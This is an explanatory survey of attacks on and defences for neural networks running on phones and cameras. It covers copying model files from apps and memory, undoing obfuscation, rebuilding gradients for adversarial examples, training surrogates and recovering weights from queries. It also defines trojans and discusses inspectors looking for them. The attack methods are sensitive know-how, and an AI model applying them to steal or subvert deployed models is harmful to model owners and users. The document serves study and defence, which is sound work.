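# Security of neural networks deployed on devices: model extraction, tampering and trojan detection

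## How neural networks run on devices, and who can see what

An edge device is a phone, camera, vehicle, drone, sensor or similar machine that runs a neural network locally instead of sending its data to a server. Running the network locally is already common, and it gives quicker answers, works without a connection and keeps pictures and recordings on the device. Google's *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms* reports that LiteRT, the company's software for running models on devices, reaches more than 100,000 applications and billions of users. Meta's counterpart, ExecuTorch, handles billions of inferences a day across the company's apps and smart glasses (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *ExecuTorch*).

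A model on a device is in the hands of people its maker does not control. The owner is whoever trained the model or sells it. The device holder physically has the device, and may be a customer, a thief or a soldier who has picked up a crashed drone. The inspector wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the model or hidden malicious behaviour in it. For a car camera that reads traffic signs, the owner is the company that trained the sign recogniser, the device holder is the driver, and the inspector might be a road-safety authority.

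### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The camera's network takes the brightness values of a picture, multiplies them by learned numbers, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero and passes the rest to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with numbers of its own. In symbols, one such layer computes

h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the layer's input and W and b hold its learned numbers. Those learned numbers are the weights. Together with the architecture (the number, kind and order of the layers) they determine what the network computes for any picture. The camera's last layer produces one score for each kind of sign. Running a trained network on an input is called inference.

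A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the calculation, showing how much the output would change if that number changed slightly. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces errors. The slopes for the pixels show which small changes to a picture would push the answer from "stop" towards "speed limit 80". Attackers want gradients for that reason, and so do people searching a model for hidden behaviour.

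### From the training server to the camera

The owner trains the sign recogniser on a server, in a framework such as PyTorch, where each weight is typically a 32-bit floating-point number. A converter then records the network's calculation as a fixed graph of basic operations. ExecuTorch builds every model from a set of fewer than 300 basic operations, so a small program on the device can carry out all of them. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) distinguishes converters that write a format suited to many makers' hardware from those that write for a single family of chips.

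Quantisation, which stores the weights as low-precision numbers, takes place during conversion or just after it. The usual method replaces each weight r by an integer q:

q = round(r / s) + z, and in the other direction r ≈ s(q − z).

Here, s is the step size and z is the integer that represents zero. With s = 0.02 and z = 0, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 21, which converts back to 0.42. Using 8 bits instead of 32 makes the model about four times smaller. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) reports an accuracy loss below 1% for a properly calibrated model.

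Anyone with the file for an 8-bit model can apply the second formula to get an approximate 32-bit copy, so rounding the weights does not hide them. Standard gradient methods fail on the 8-bit model, because integers change in steps rather than smoothly, but they work on the copy. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes this recovery for the model in Google's SafetyCore application and concludes that quantisation "does not act as a security mechanism".

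Next the owner packs the model into a file. Google's LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, uses .tflite files, Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel, and ExecuTorch uses .pte. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, explains that such files hold the structure, the weights and the format of inputs and outputs, and often extras such as the list of sign names. Apple's tools compile an .mlmodel file into a folder whose format the company does not document. A .pte file contains a list of instructions and separate blocks of data, some of which may hold parts of the model already translated for a particular accelerator. The device can map those blocks into memory without copying them, in which case the bytes in memory are the same as those in storage.

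Anyone who holds the device and can reach the model file can read it, unless the model's owner has encrypted it. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 Core ML items from Apple system images and devices, and found learned parameters in plain form in 368 of them. One virtual test device running iOS 26.1 held 320 model files. The count of 368 may be too high, because 43 of the 281 blocks of raw weights behind it passed the test for readable weights only on samples in which every value was the same, which is weak evidence that they hold weights. It may also be too low, because for compiled models the test covered only 32-bit numbers and would have missed readable weights in 8-bit form.

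When the camera switches on, a program called the runtime loads the file and reserves memory for intermediate results. For each frame, ordinary code resizes the picture and normalises its brightness. The runtime then runs the network's operations on the main processor, or hands groups of them to a graphics chip or a neural accelerator. More ordinary code turns the scores into the word "stop" and passes it to the display or the brakes. The code before and after the network lies outside the model file, so someone who modifies that code can change what the camera reports without changing the weights.

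Encryption protects the model file until the app loads it. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains how developers can encrypt a model when they build an app, which then loads it like any other built-in model. An ordinary runtime cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the app must decrypt the model first. Huang and colleagues report several attacks that copy the decrypted model from memory.

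### Kinds of access, and kinds of attack

White-box access means being able to read a model's architecture and weights, and so to compute gradients and internal activations (the intermediate results of each layer). Computing gradients for a model on a phone can take extra work, because the usual mobile formats support only inference. Huang and colleagues describe tools that rebuild such a file into a version that supports gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a stricter definition of white-box attacks, in which the attacker also knows the training data, which a captured camera would not normally contain.

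Query-only access, or black-box access, means being able to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, and nothing else. How much someone can learn from each query depends on what the output includes. Suppose a camera looking at a stop sign reports "stop, 0.62". If an experimenter sticks a small patch on the sign and the score drops to 0.58, they learn that the patch lowers the score. With hard-label output, which gives only the chosen class, the camera reports "stop" both times and the experimenter learns very little.

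Model extraction is obtaining a model's weights, or a surrogate model (a copy trained or reconstructed to imitate the original), without the owner's permission. NIST's glossary limits the term to extracting details of the architecture and parameters, but much of the research on devices also includes surrogates. The difference may not matter to a competitor who wants a working sign recogniser.

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, is usually a pattern in the input. A trojaned camera might read every sign correctly except a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, which it reports as "speed limit 80". NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model's visible mistakes would make users suspicious. The attacker could be someone who supplied training data, an employee of the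 owner, or a device holder who altered the model file afterwards. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has modified.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose code and data the operating system cannot read or change. *RFC 9397*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, defines it as an environment where outside code cannot tamper with the code inside, or read or tamper with the data used by that code. The definition does not cover physical attacks, such as probing the hardware.

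Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which software or model it has loaded. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general scheme. A protected component of the device measures the software, for instance by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the bytes), and signs the result. A verifier compares this evidence with the values it expects, and a third party uses the outcome to decide whether to trust the device. One use case in the RFC is a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". A camera, for example, would start up, prove to the manufacturer's server that its protected environment is in an approved state, and only then receive the key to its encrypted model.

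### Four attackers and their budgets

Whether a protection works depends on who is attacking. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, distinguish four profiles:

- **Query access.** The attacker chooses inputs and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design. For the camera, this is someone holding up printed signs and watching the display.
- **Software control.** The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, though nothing inside the trusted boundary.
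- **Device capture.** The attacker holds the device, and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use and radio emissions, and attempt to induce some faults.
- **Laboratory access.** The attacker can also open the chip's package and place probes on the circuit.

The profiles cannot be strictly ranked. Some fault attacks need only software, and a person who holds a device does not automatically control its TEE. The practicality of an attack also varies within a profile. Huang and colleagues point out that watching a model run is easy on one's own phone and much harder on somebody else's.

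A claim such as "nobody can steal the model from this camera" is untestable until it specifies how hard the thief may try. Oesch and colleagues therefore ask every security claim to state a budget: the number of queries or side-channel traces, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. (A side channel is an indirect source of information such as power use or timing, and a trace is one recording of it.)

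A cloud service can count a customer's queries and cut the customer off, but a camera on a workbench may have nobody watching it. At 30 frames a second, the camera answers about 2.6 million queries a day, so a defence tested against 10,000 queries has been tested against less than six minutes of use. An attacker can also record the same calculation many times and average the recordings, or traces. Random noise falls with the square root of their number, so averaging 10,000 traces leaves a tenth of the noise that averaging 100 does. If every camera of a given type runs the same model, one successful extraction exposes them all. An owner who ships varied models may limit the damage, but Oesch and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink as the attacker collects more devices, and want results reported for each number captured.

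Their main scenario also assumes that the owner and the release process are trustworthy. That is reasonable for an owner worried about thieves, but not for an inspector, whose job includes looking for trojans that arrive through the official release.

### What each party can see

The table sets out the position for the sign-reading camera, for an inspector who has a camera but no help from the owner.

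| Deployment | Owner | Device holder | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Weights, architecture and training records | Weights and architecture, from storage or memory | The same as the device holder: white-box access |
| Encrypted file, decrypted into ordinary memory | The same, plus the key | Inputs and outputs; the weights too, with enough control of the software to read memory | Inputs and outputs; the weights only by defeating the encryption as a thief would |
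| Whole model sealed in a TEE | The same, plus attestation of what the device has loaded | Inputs and outputs, and physical traces such as power use | Inputs and outputs, and attestation if the owner makes it available |

Further down the table, both the thief and the inspector have less access. A TEE cannot distinguish a person who wants to copy the weights from one who wants to check them, so it limits both to queries. The inspector may well be worse off, because a thief will try power measurements and fault attacks that a public authority or a customer bound by a licence might not be free to use. The inspector also has to use queries to find behaviour that almost never appears, while a thief may need only a copy that is right most of the time.

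The owner's column reflects what the owner knows it shipped, which may differ from what a particular camera is running today. Without attestation, the owner has to rely on what the device reports. The bottom row is an ideal case, because TEEs on edge devices usually have little secure memory. Most designs therefore put only part of the model inside the TEE and leave the remaining layers exposed.

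### Where the research has gone

Published work on protecting these models mostly takes the owner's side. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for models running on devices. From 260 search results they kept 61 papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. (Their introduction gives a total of 71, which probably includes ten earlier surveys that they discuss separately.) They sorted the papers by the kind of attack involved:

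| Kind of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Physical, such as side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy of data | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity, such as tampering and backdoors | 2 | 3 |
| Availability, such as draining the battery | 1 | 0 |

The defence column adds up to 43, one short of the 44 defence papers selected. Theft accounts for 27 of the 44, or 61%, which the abstract rounds to half and the conclusion to two thirds. By any of these figures, defences against theft far outnumber the three that deal with integrity, the category closest to the inspector's concern.

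Some of this imbalance may come from the search terms. The defence query included terms such as "obfuscation", "model protection" and "trusted execution", which favour research on secrecy, but none for inspecting a model or detecting a trojan. Both queries also required a phrase such as "on-device model" or "TinyML" (machine learning on microcontrollers). General research on finding trojans in neural networks would often lack such a phrase, so Tsiatsikas and colleagues would have missed much of it.

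## Taking the model file from an app or from memory

The most direct way to extract a model is to copy it. Static extraction means copying the model from the app's files without running the app. If the owner has encrypted those files, an attacker can use dynamic extraction, which means running the app, watching what it loads, and copying the model from memory after the app has decrypted it.

### Finding the model in an app package

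An Android app is a compressed archive of program code, pictures and other files, which anyone can unpack. File endings such as .tflite often identify the model, but many developers use names of their own. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a manual check of 100 apps, 24 of which followed no clear naming convention. Some of the models had endings like .bin or .dat, which are used for almost any kind of file.

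Their scanner therefore combined several clues. It looked for known endings and for folder names such as "models", ignored files under 8 KB, and required the app to contain a machine-learning library. To decide whether a model was encrypted, it measured the entropy of the file's bytes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i, from 0 to 255. A file that repeats one byte scores 0, and a long file of random bytes scores almost 8. Encrypted data looks random, whereas ordinary model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99, after excluding compressed files, which also look random. That is slightly too strict for small files. Even perfectly random bytes average only about 7.98 in a 10 KB file, because some values turn up more often than others by chance, so the scanner would have classed some small encrypted models as unprotected.

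Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 apps with models on the device, of which 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. On Google Play, 26% of such apps encrypted their models, against 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. The unprotected share is higher when counted by file, at 4,254 of 6,522 model files, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%. The researchers counted obfuscated models as unprotected, on the grounds that a thief can reuse a model without understanding it. Searching app packages alone misses models downloaded after installation, which the researchers concluded was the case for 109 apps that had a machine-learning library but no model.

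Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same scanner on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. It found about 16,500 model files, about 3,000 of them distinct. The researchers could read 48.81% of all the files and 33.83% of the distinct ones, so the readable models appeared in more apps, on average, than the protected ones.

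Both percentages are shares of models. Nayan and colleagues call them consistent with the earlier study's range of 34% to 76%, but that range is the share of apps without protection in each store. The comparable figure is the 65% of files, which suggests some improvement, although the two collections came from different mixes of stores. Within the newer collection, the readable share rose between 2020 and 2023.

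iPhone apps are open to the same kind of search. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Hu and others that located Core ML models by their file endings. Hu's team also attacked models in iPhone apps by using the Android version of the same app as a stand-in, so an owner who protects only the iPhone version may have gained little. Readable files were still common on Apple's platform in 2026, when Agyemang and colleagues made their count of Core ML items.

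### Copying the decrypted model from memory

Encrypting the stored file works well against this kind of search, because the file is useless without the key. Nayan and colleagues needed only 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone. Samsung's Knox security platform and Apple's Core ML tools both offer model encryption. Some Android developers have undone the benefit by shipping the key in the same package as the model.

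Even a well-hidden key protects only the stored copy of the model, because the decrypted model is in memory that the app can read. An attacker who controls the phone can insert code into the running app, a technique called instrumentation, and read the same memory. Running the model inside protected hardware is meant to prevent this.

Sun and colleagues built a tool to test how well encryption held up against instrumentation. By default, it waited until the app released a large block of memory, when any model in it would be complete and decrypted. If that failed, it could copy the model during loading or just after decryption, or copy all of the app's working memory. It recognised models by the layer names and format markers inside them. For unfamiliar formats, it looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file. The default method worked for 12 of the 15 apps they list in detail.

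Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each of its models separately, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. The tool still captured decrypted models, because the app had to remove every layer before it could use them.

Sun and colleagues tried 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 and extracted models from 18. That is 62% of the apps where the feature ran (the paper prints 66%) and 22% of the apps they tried. Many of the other attempts ended before extraction began, for example because an app required a local phone number or bank account. Because many developers buy models from the same few suppliers, 347 apps used the models and protections that the tool had defeated.

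Nayan and colleagues later tried the same tool on 10 encrypted models but recovered none of them in full. They met the same registration barriers, and the tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) set out to automate more of the work. According to Huang and colleagues, its tool analyses an app's code to find the parts that use the model, then instruments the running app to extract and reuse the model. Huang and colleagues still judge model stealing to be "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and machine-learning software.

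These results are compatible. The success rates are low because the surveys tried to take many models with modest effort on each. A competitor who wants one particular model can get the phone number, open the bank account and spend weeks on an unfamiliar format. The sign-reading camera would not require an account, since its model starts running when the camera is switched on. A failed attempt in a survey is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from a determined attacker. Custom formats do make theft harder, and a success against a widely sold commercial format is little guide to how long a custom one would take to break.

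### Getting gradients from an inference-only file

A thief can use a copied model file to classify pictures straight away. Making adversarial examples efficiently also requires gradients, so the thief must first convert the inference-only file to a format that supports them. This is possible because the file still contains the weights and the list of operations.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tried this on 244 TensorFlow Lite models from a collection of 173,905 Google Play apps. They translated each model into ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, and from there into PyTorch. Existing converters succeeded with only 16 of the 244. The team's own tool, REOM, repaired the ONNX version before the last step and succeeded with 226, or 93%. It made three kinds of repair:

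- **Integer weights.** An 8-bit model needs an extra operation to turn its stored integers back into decimal numbers, and this operation blocked the conversion. REOM applies the formula r ≈ s(q − z) once, stores the results as ordinary weights and deletes the operation.
- **Mobile-only operations.** REOM replaces these with combinations of basic ones. Turning a value x into an 8-bit integer, for example, becomes clip(x / s + z, 0, 255), where "clip" limits the result to the range from 0 to 255. This version leaves out the rounding, so within that range the output changes smoothly and has a usable slope.
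- **Custom operations.** REOM looks for a standard operation with a similar name, runs the model with each version on 100 random inputs and accepts the replacement if the outputs nearly agree. This worked for only 6 of the 24 models that needed it, and the other 18 account for all of REOM's failures.

The converted models behaved much like the originals. On nine image classifiers with public test data, accuracy changed by at most 1.36 percentage points.

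Zhou and colleagues then made adversarial examples on the converted copies and tested them on the original mobile models. For comparison, they built surrogates by training similar public models further on suitable pictures. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the models misclassified after the attack, as a range across the nine models. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

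| Size of change | Made on the converted copy | Made on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 89% | 0% to 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 15% to 96% | 0.2% to 20% |
| 1.0 | 96% to 100% | 2% to 41% |

The abstract reports that the attack's success rate rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Those figures come from a single model, a classifier of everyday objects, and compare the surrogate at size 1.0 with the converted copy at size 0.01. At size 0.01, the attack fooled a sign-language classifier only 0.6% of the time. The converted copy's advantage is more convincing with both attacks at size 1.0, because it then holds for all nine models. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign, attacks at size 1.0 succeeded 72% to 99.9% of the time with the converted copy and at most 11% of the time with a surrogate.

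### Hiding the model in software

Obfuscation is meant to make a model hard to read but still able to run. ModelObfuscator, an early tool for mobile models, gives the operations random names, hides the weights from programs that read model files, and adds decoy layers and connections. Huang and colleagues report that it adds about 1% to running time, 20% to memory use and between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to package size.

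*DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with ModelObfuscator, later broke that defence. An obfuscated convolution may be named "wripyx", but the runtime still has to find the code for "wripyx" and supply it with the correct weights. The attack records the weights as the runtime supplies them. It finds decoys by replacing each operation in turn with one that only copies its input. If the model's output stays the same, the operation was a decoy. The attack then identifies the remaining operations from the shapes of their data, or by testing which standard operation gives the same output.

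On ten obfuscated models, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weights on average and took 5 to 20 minutes per model. Two of the models came from Android apps and the rest from a public library. The test shows that this style of obfuscation fails once an attacker can instrument the software, but it does not measure the effort of getting past a commercial app's other defences, such as checks that detect instrumentation.

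The same team proposed a stronger method, also called DynaMO, in which the software never restores the original weights. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a number a and divides those of a later layer by the same number. For two layers without anything between them, the factors cancel:

(W₂ / a)(aW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

A similar trick works across the common step that sets negative values to zero, as long as a is positive. Huang and colleagues report that DynaMO reduced the share of recovered weights from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory.

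That measure counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original. The rescaled network gives the same answers as the original, so an attacker who copies all of its weights and operations as they run, including the decoys, should end up with a working sign recogniser. DynaMO makes it harder to learn the original weights and design, but offers much less protection against someone who only wants a working model. Huang and colleagues see this as a general limit of obfuscation, because an obfuscated model still has to compute the original function, and running it exposes information that an attacker can use.

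Other tools remove the model file. CustomDLCoder turns the model into C or C++ code, so a scanner that looks for model files finds nothing. Compiled code is harder to interpret than a standard model file, but it can still be read. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, a system that takes models compiled with a different tool, TVM, and rebuilds them in a form that an attacker can train further.

Language models on devices are also vulnerable because their owners often adapt them from public models. ArrowMatch, another attack in the survey by Huang and colleagues, targets designs that disguise the weights before sending them outside protected hardware. It compares the directions of the disguised weights with those in the public model and uses the closest matches to recover the private weights.

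### What a stolen copy makes possible

A competitor with a stolen model saves the cost of developing or licensing one. Sun and colleagues estimate the development cost at $772,040, of which $725,000 is a year's pay for five engineers, so the total depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the team. The facial-recognition company Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline.

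A stolen copy also helps people who want to fool the model. Huang and colleagues object that most such attacks require control of the input, which on a phone only the user normally has. This is a good objection when the target is somebody else's photo app, but a weaker one for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, because the attacker is the user. Sun and colleagues found the same liveness model in 81 apps, and more than 100 banking and loan apps that relied on on-device models. The objection also does not apply to the sign-reading camera, since anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

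An attacker does not always need an exact copy of the model. Yujin Huang and Chunyang Chen studied Android apps whose developers had adapted public models. They built close imitations from those public models and fooled 38 of 53 apps. Deng and others extracted models from memory where they could. When they could not read a model, they collected pictures suited to the app's apparent task and trained a surrogate model on them.

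Every installation of an app usually contains the same model, so an attacker can develop an adversarial example on their own phone and expect it to work on everyone else's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, found that common defences, such as training the model on adversarial examples, gave almost no protection in this situation. The attacker also has the defended model and can design the attack around it.

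The paper's alternative, VeilNN, gives each user a slightly different model. It splits and merges layers, inserts neurons whose effects cancel out, and makes small changes to the weights. Adversarial examples made on one variant fooled the other variants 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for examples made on the original model. These experiments used standard research networks and image datasets rather than real apps. Across five attack methods, an average of 49.19% of attacks failed at the recommended settings, so about half still worked. The paper's conclusion incorrectly describes this failure rate as a reduction in the success rate.

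A related method by several of the same researchers did better. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Mind Your Boundaries*, each row w of a weight matrix is split into a length and a direction:

w = m·d, where m = ‖w‖ and d = w / ‖w‖.

The method adds random noise to the largest entries of the direction d, scales d back to length 1 and multiplies it by the unchanged length m. The researchers expect the length to preserve most ordinary answers, while the new direction moves the class boundaries that adversarial examples exploit. Each device can get different noise without retraining. The method blocked 68.68% of attacks on average, against 22.32% for the best competing defence, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. After quantisation, it still blocked 59.63%.

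Both methods are weaker against an attacker who collects models from many devices. If the noise on each device is independent, averaging the weights from 100 devices should leave roughly a tenth of the noise, giving the attacker a close copy of the original model. VeilNN makes this averaging harder by varying the layers as well as the weights. If the attacker still recovers the original, the 80.03% success rate applies.

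## Reconstructing a model from its answers

Someone who cannot copy a model's file or read the model from memory can still feed it pictures and record its answers. In an example by Nayan and colleagues, a thief turns to this method after the owner has encrypted the file, moved the model into protected hardware and disguised its side channels. How well the method works depends on what kind of copy the thief wants.

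### Three kinds of copy

Suppose the sign-reading camera works well but mistakes faded "30" signs for "80". A competitor wants a surrogate that reads signs just as accurately, and would welcome one that reads the faded signs correctly. Someone designing stickers to fool the camera wants a surrogate that gives the same answers as the camera, including the wrong ones, because adversarial examples made on a close imitation are more likely to work on the original. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call the first goal accuracy and the second fidelity. The hardest goal is a copy that gives the same output as the original for every possible input, even meaningless noise. Attackers pursue it by working out the original's weights.

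A thief who keeps a stolen camera offline can pursue any of these goals without facing the query limits and logs that protect a model on a server.

### Training a surrogate

The attacker gathers pictures that suit the task, such as photographs of road signs, and shows them to the camera. Each picture and its answer become a training example for a new network. If the original gives class k the score pₖ and the surrogate gives it qₖ, training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce

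L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ,

averaged over the pictures. With hard-label output, pₖ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, so the surrogate learns that a sign was "stop" but not that "no entry" came a close second. Finally, the attacker shows both networks new pictures and counts how often they choose the same class.

Attackers need fewer queries if they choose them well. In active learning, they query the original model on the pictures most likely to improve the surrogate, such as those the surrogate classifies with the least confidence. In semi-supervised learning, they also train the surrogate on pictures they never submit to the original, for instance by using the surrogate's own predictions as labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested semi-supervised learning on small images of house numbers and of animals and vehicles. The table gives accuracy on the task.

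| | House numbers | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Surrogate, 250 queries | 79.3% | 53.4% |
| Surrogate, 4,000 queries | 94.3% | 86.5% |
| Surrogate, 250 queries plus unlabelled pictures | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Surrogate, 4,000 queries plus unlabelled pictures | 97.1% | 93.3% |

Using unlabelled images cut the number of queries at least sixteenfold. But the test favoured the attacker, because these were the original model's training images, which a real attacker would rarely have.

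The same researchers imitated a much larger model, which had 193 million weights and was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The original sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with 84.2% accuracy, and the best surrogate reached 64.5% after about 130,000 queries. A similar network trained on the same photographs with their public labels, without any queries, reached 62.5%. Most of the surrogate's accuracy therefore came from the photographs, and the original's answers mainly saved the work of labelling them.

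Starting from a public pretrained network also reduces the number of queries the attacker needs, and Nayan and colleagues mention it as an aid to this kind of attack. The network's early layers already detect edges, shapes and textures, so the attacker may only have to fit the last layer. If the public network produces 1,000 features and the camera distinguishes 50 signs, that layer has 50,000 weights, whereas the whole network has millions. The public network helps more if the owner adapted the same one, and more still if the attacker can read disguised weights that leave the protected hardware.

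Surrogates rarely reproduce all of the original's errors. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates of a clothing classifier and varied only the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The surrogates agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random noise. The researchers treat 93.4% as a ceiling even for an attacker who has the original's training data. That figure is specific to the clothing images, since their surrogates reached 97.6% agreement on house numbers. Agreement probably drops on unusual inputs for other classifiers too, because training only pushes a surrogate to match the original on pictures like those in its training data.

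### Recovering weights from bends

The step that sets negative values to zero, max(0, u), is known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). A network built with it has an output made of straight pieces joined at bends, and the bends reveal the weights. Take a network with one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1.

An attacker who knows this form but not the numbers asks for f(0), f(1), f(3) and f(4), and gets 1, 1, 7 and 13. The output is flat on the left and rises by 6 per unit on the right, so the two lines meet at x = 2, the neuron's threshold. The change in slope, 6, is the incoming weight, 2, times the outgoing weight, 3. The attacker cannot recover the 2 and the 3 separately from any queries, because 6·ReLU(x − 2) + 1 matches the original function at every x.

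A neuron with many inputs computes ReLU(w·x + b), and its threshold is a surface instead of a point. At a point on that surface, the attacker measures the change of slope along each input. Along input i, the change is a·wᵢ, where a is the neuron's effect on the final output. Dividing two such changes removes a:

(change along i) / (change along k) = wᵢ / wₖ.

This gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The attacker then finds b, up to the same factor, by solving w·x + b = 0 at the bend. Once the attacker has every neuron in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's output and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

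As with DynaMO's rescaling, a positive factor makes no difference to what the network computes, and neither does the order of its neurons. For a layer h = ReLU(Wx + b) followed by z = Vh + c, Oesch and colleagues write the general rule as

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹,

where P reorders the neurons and D multiplies each of them by a positive number. The next layer undoes both changes, so z stays the same. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders. "Recovering the weights" therefore means recovering one of many sets that all compute the same function.

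The scaling rule fails for some other activation functions. ReLU6, which some mobile networks use, also caps the neuron's output at 6. With ReLU6 in the example above, a second bend appears at x = 5, where the output reaches the cap. The bends are 3 apart, so the incoming weight must be 6 / 3 = 2. The product of the two weights is also 6, so the outgoing weight is 6 / 2 = 3.

A negative factor does matter, because it makes the neuron active on the wrong side of its threshold. In the one-neuron example, the flat side shows where the neuron is inactive. In a larger network, other neurons add their own slopes, so usually neither side is flat. Trying every combination of signs in a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

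### From linear models to hard labels

Tramèr and others were the first to recover linear models exactly, in 2016, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). A linear model w·x + b with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. Jagielski and colleagues extended exact recovery to networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and the 2020 paper extended it to several. The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and sees the full output with 64-bit precision. Even then, finding the signs of the weights could take exponential time, because the work could double with each extra neuron.

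*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) solved the sign problem for attackers who see full outputs. Its techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. The other half of the attack is finding each neuron's weights up to a constant factor. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier work had done this for at most three layers. The 2025 paper extended it to deeper networks.

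An attacker can still find the bends when hard-label output hides the slopes. Suppose a device has two inputs, x and y, and reports "yes" when y is greater than f(x), with f as in the example above. For any x, the attacker can search for the y where the answer flips, halving the range with each query. Twenty queries locate it to within a millionth of the starting range. By repeating this for many values of x, the attacker can draw the graph of f, including the bend.

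*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024; published at Eurocrypt 2025) turned this idea into an attack on whole networks. The attack follows the boundary between two answers until it bends, then measures the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. One bend almost determines the neuron's weights, and another bend caused by the same neuron elsewhere provides the remaining information. To find the sign, the attack follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. This usually happens sooner on the active side, where the neuron's changes reach the later layers. The attack repeats this test from 100 to 1,000 starting points and chooses the sign by majority vote.

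The paper reports extracting all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons, but the experiments did not do this by queries alone. The researchers used the known weights to calculate the boundary's directions, assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and did not count the weeks it would have taken to sort the bends by neuron.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only hard labels. They find each neuron's sign without extra queries by comparing its recovered weights with the boundary's directions on both sides of each bend. The similarity varies more on the neuron's active side, because the neuron contributes to the boundary only there. About 50 bends per neuron were usually enough to find the sign.

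The table lists complete attacks that used only queries. The last column shows how long the sign-reading camera would take to answer that many queries.

| Attack | Output | Neurons in hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Full | 40 and 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 3.4 hours |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Full | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 27 hours |
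| Ito and colleagues | Hard label | 4 layers of 16 | About 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Hard label | 6 layers of 16 | About 14,000 | 106 billion | 112 years |

An attacker could shorten the longer times by dividing the work among many cameras or by feeding inputs to the model faster than the lens does.

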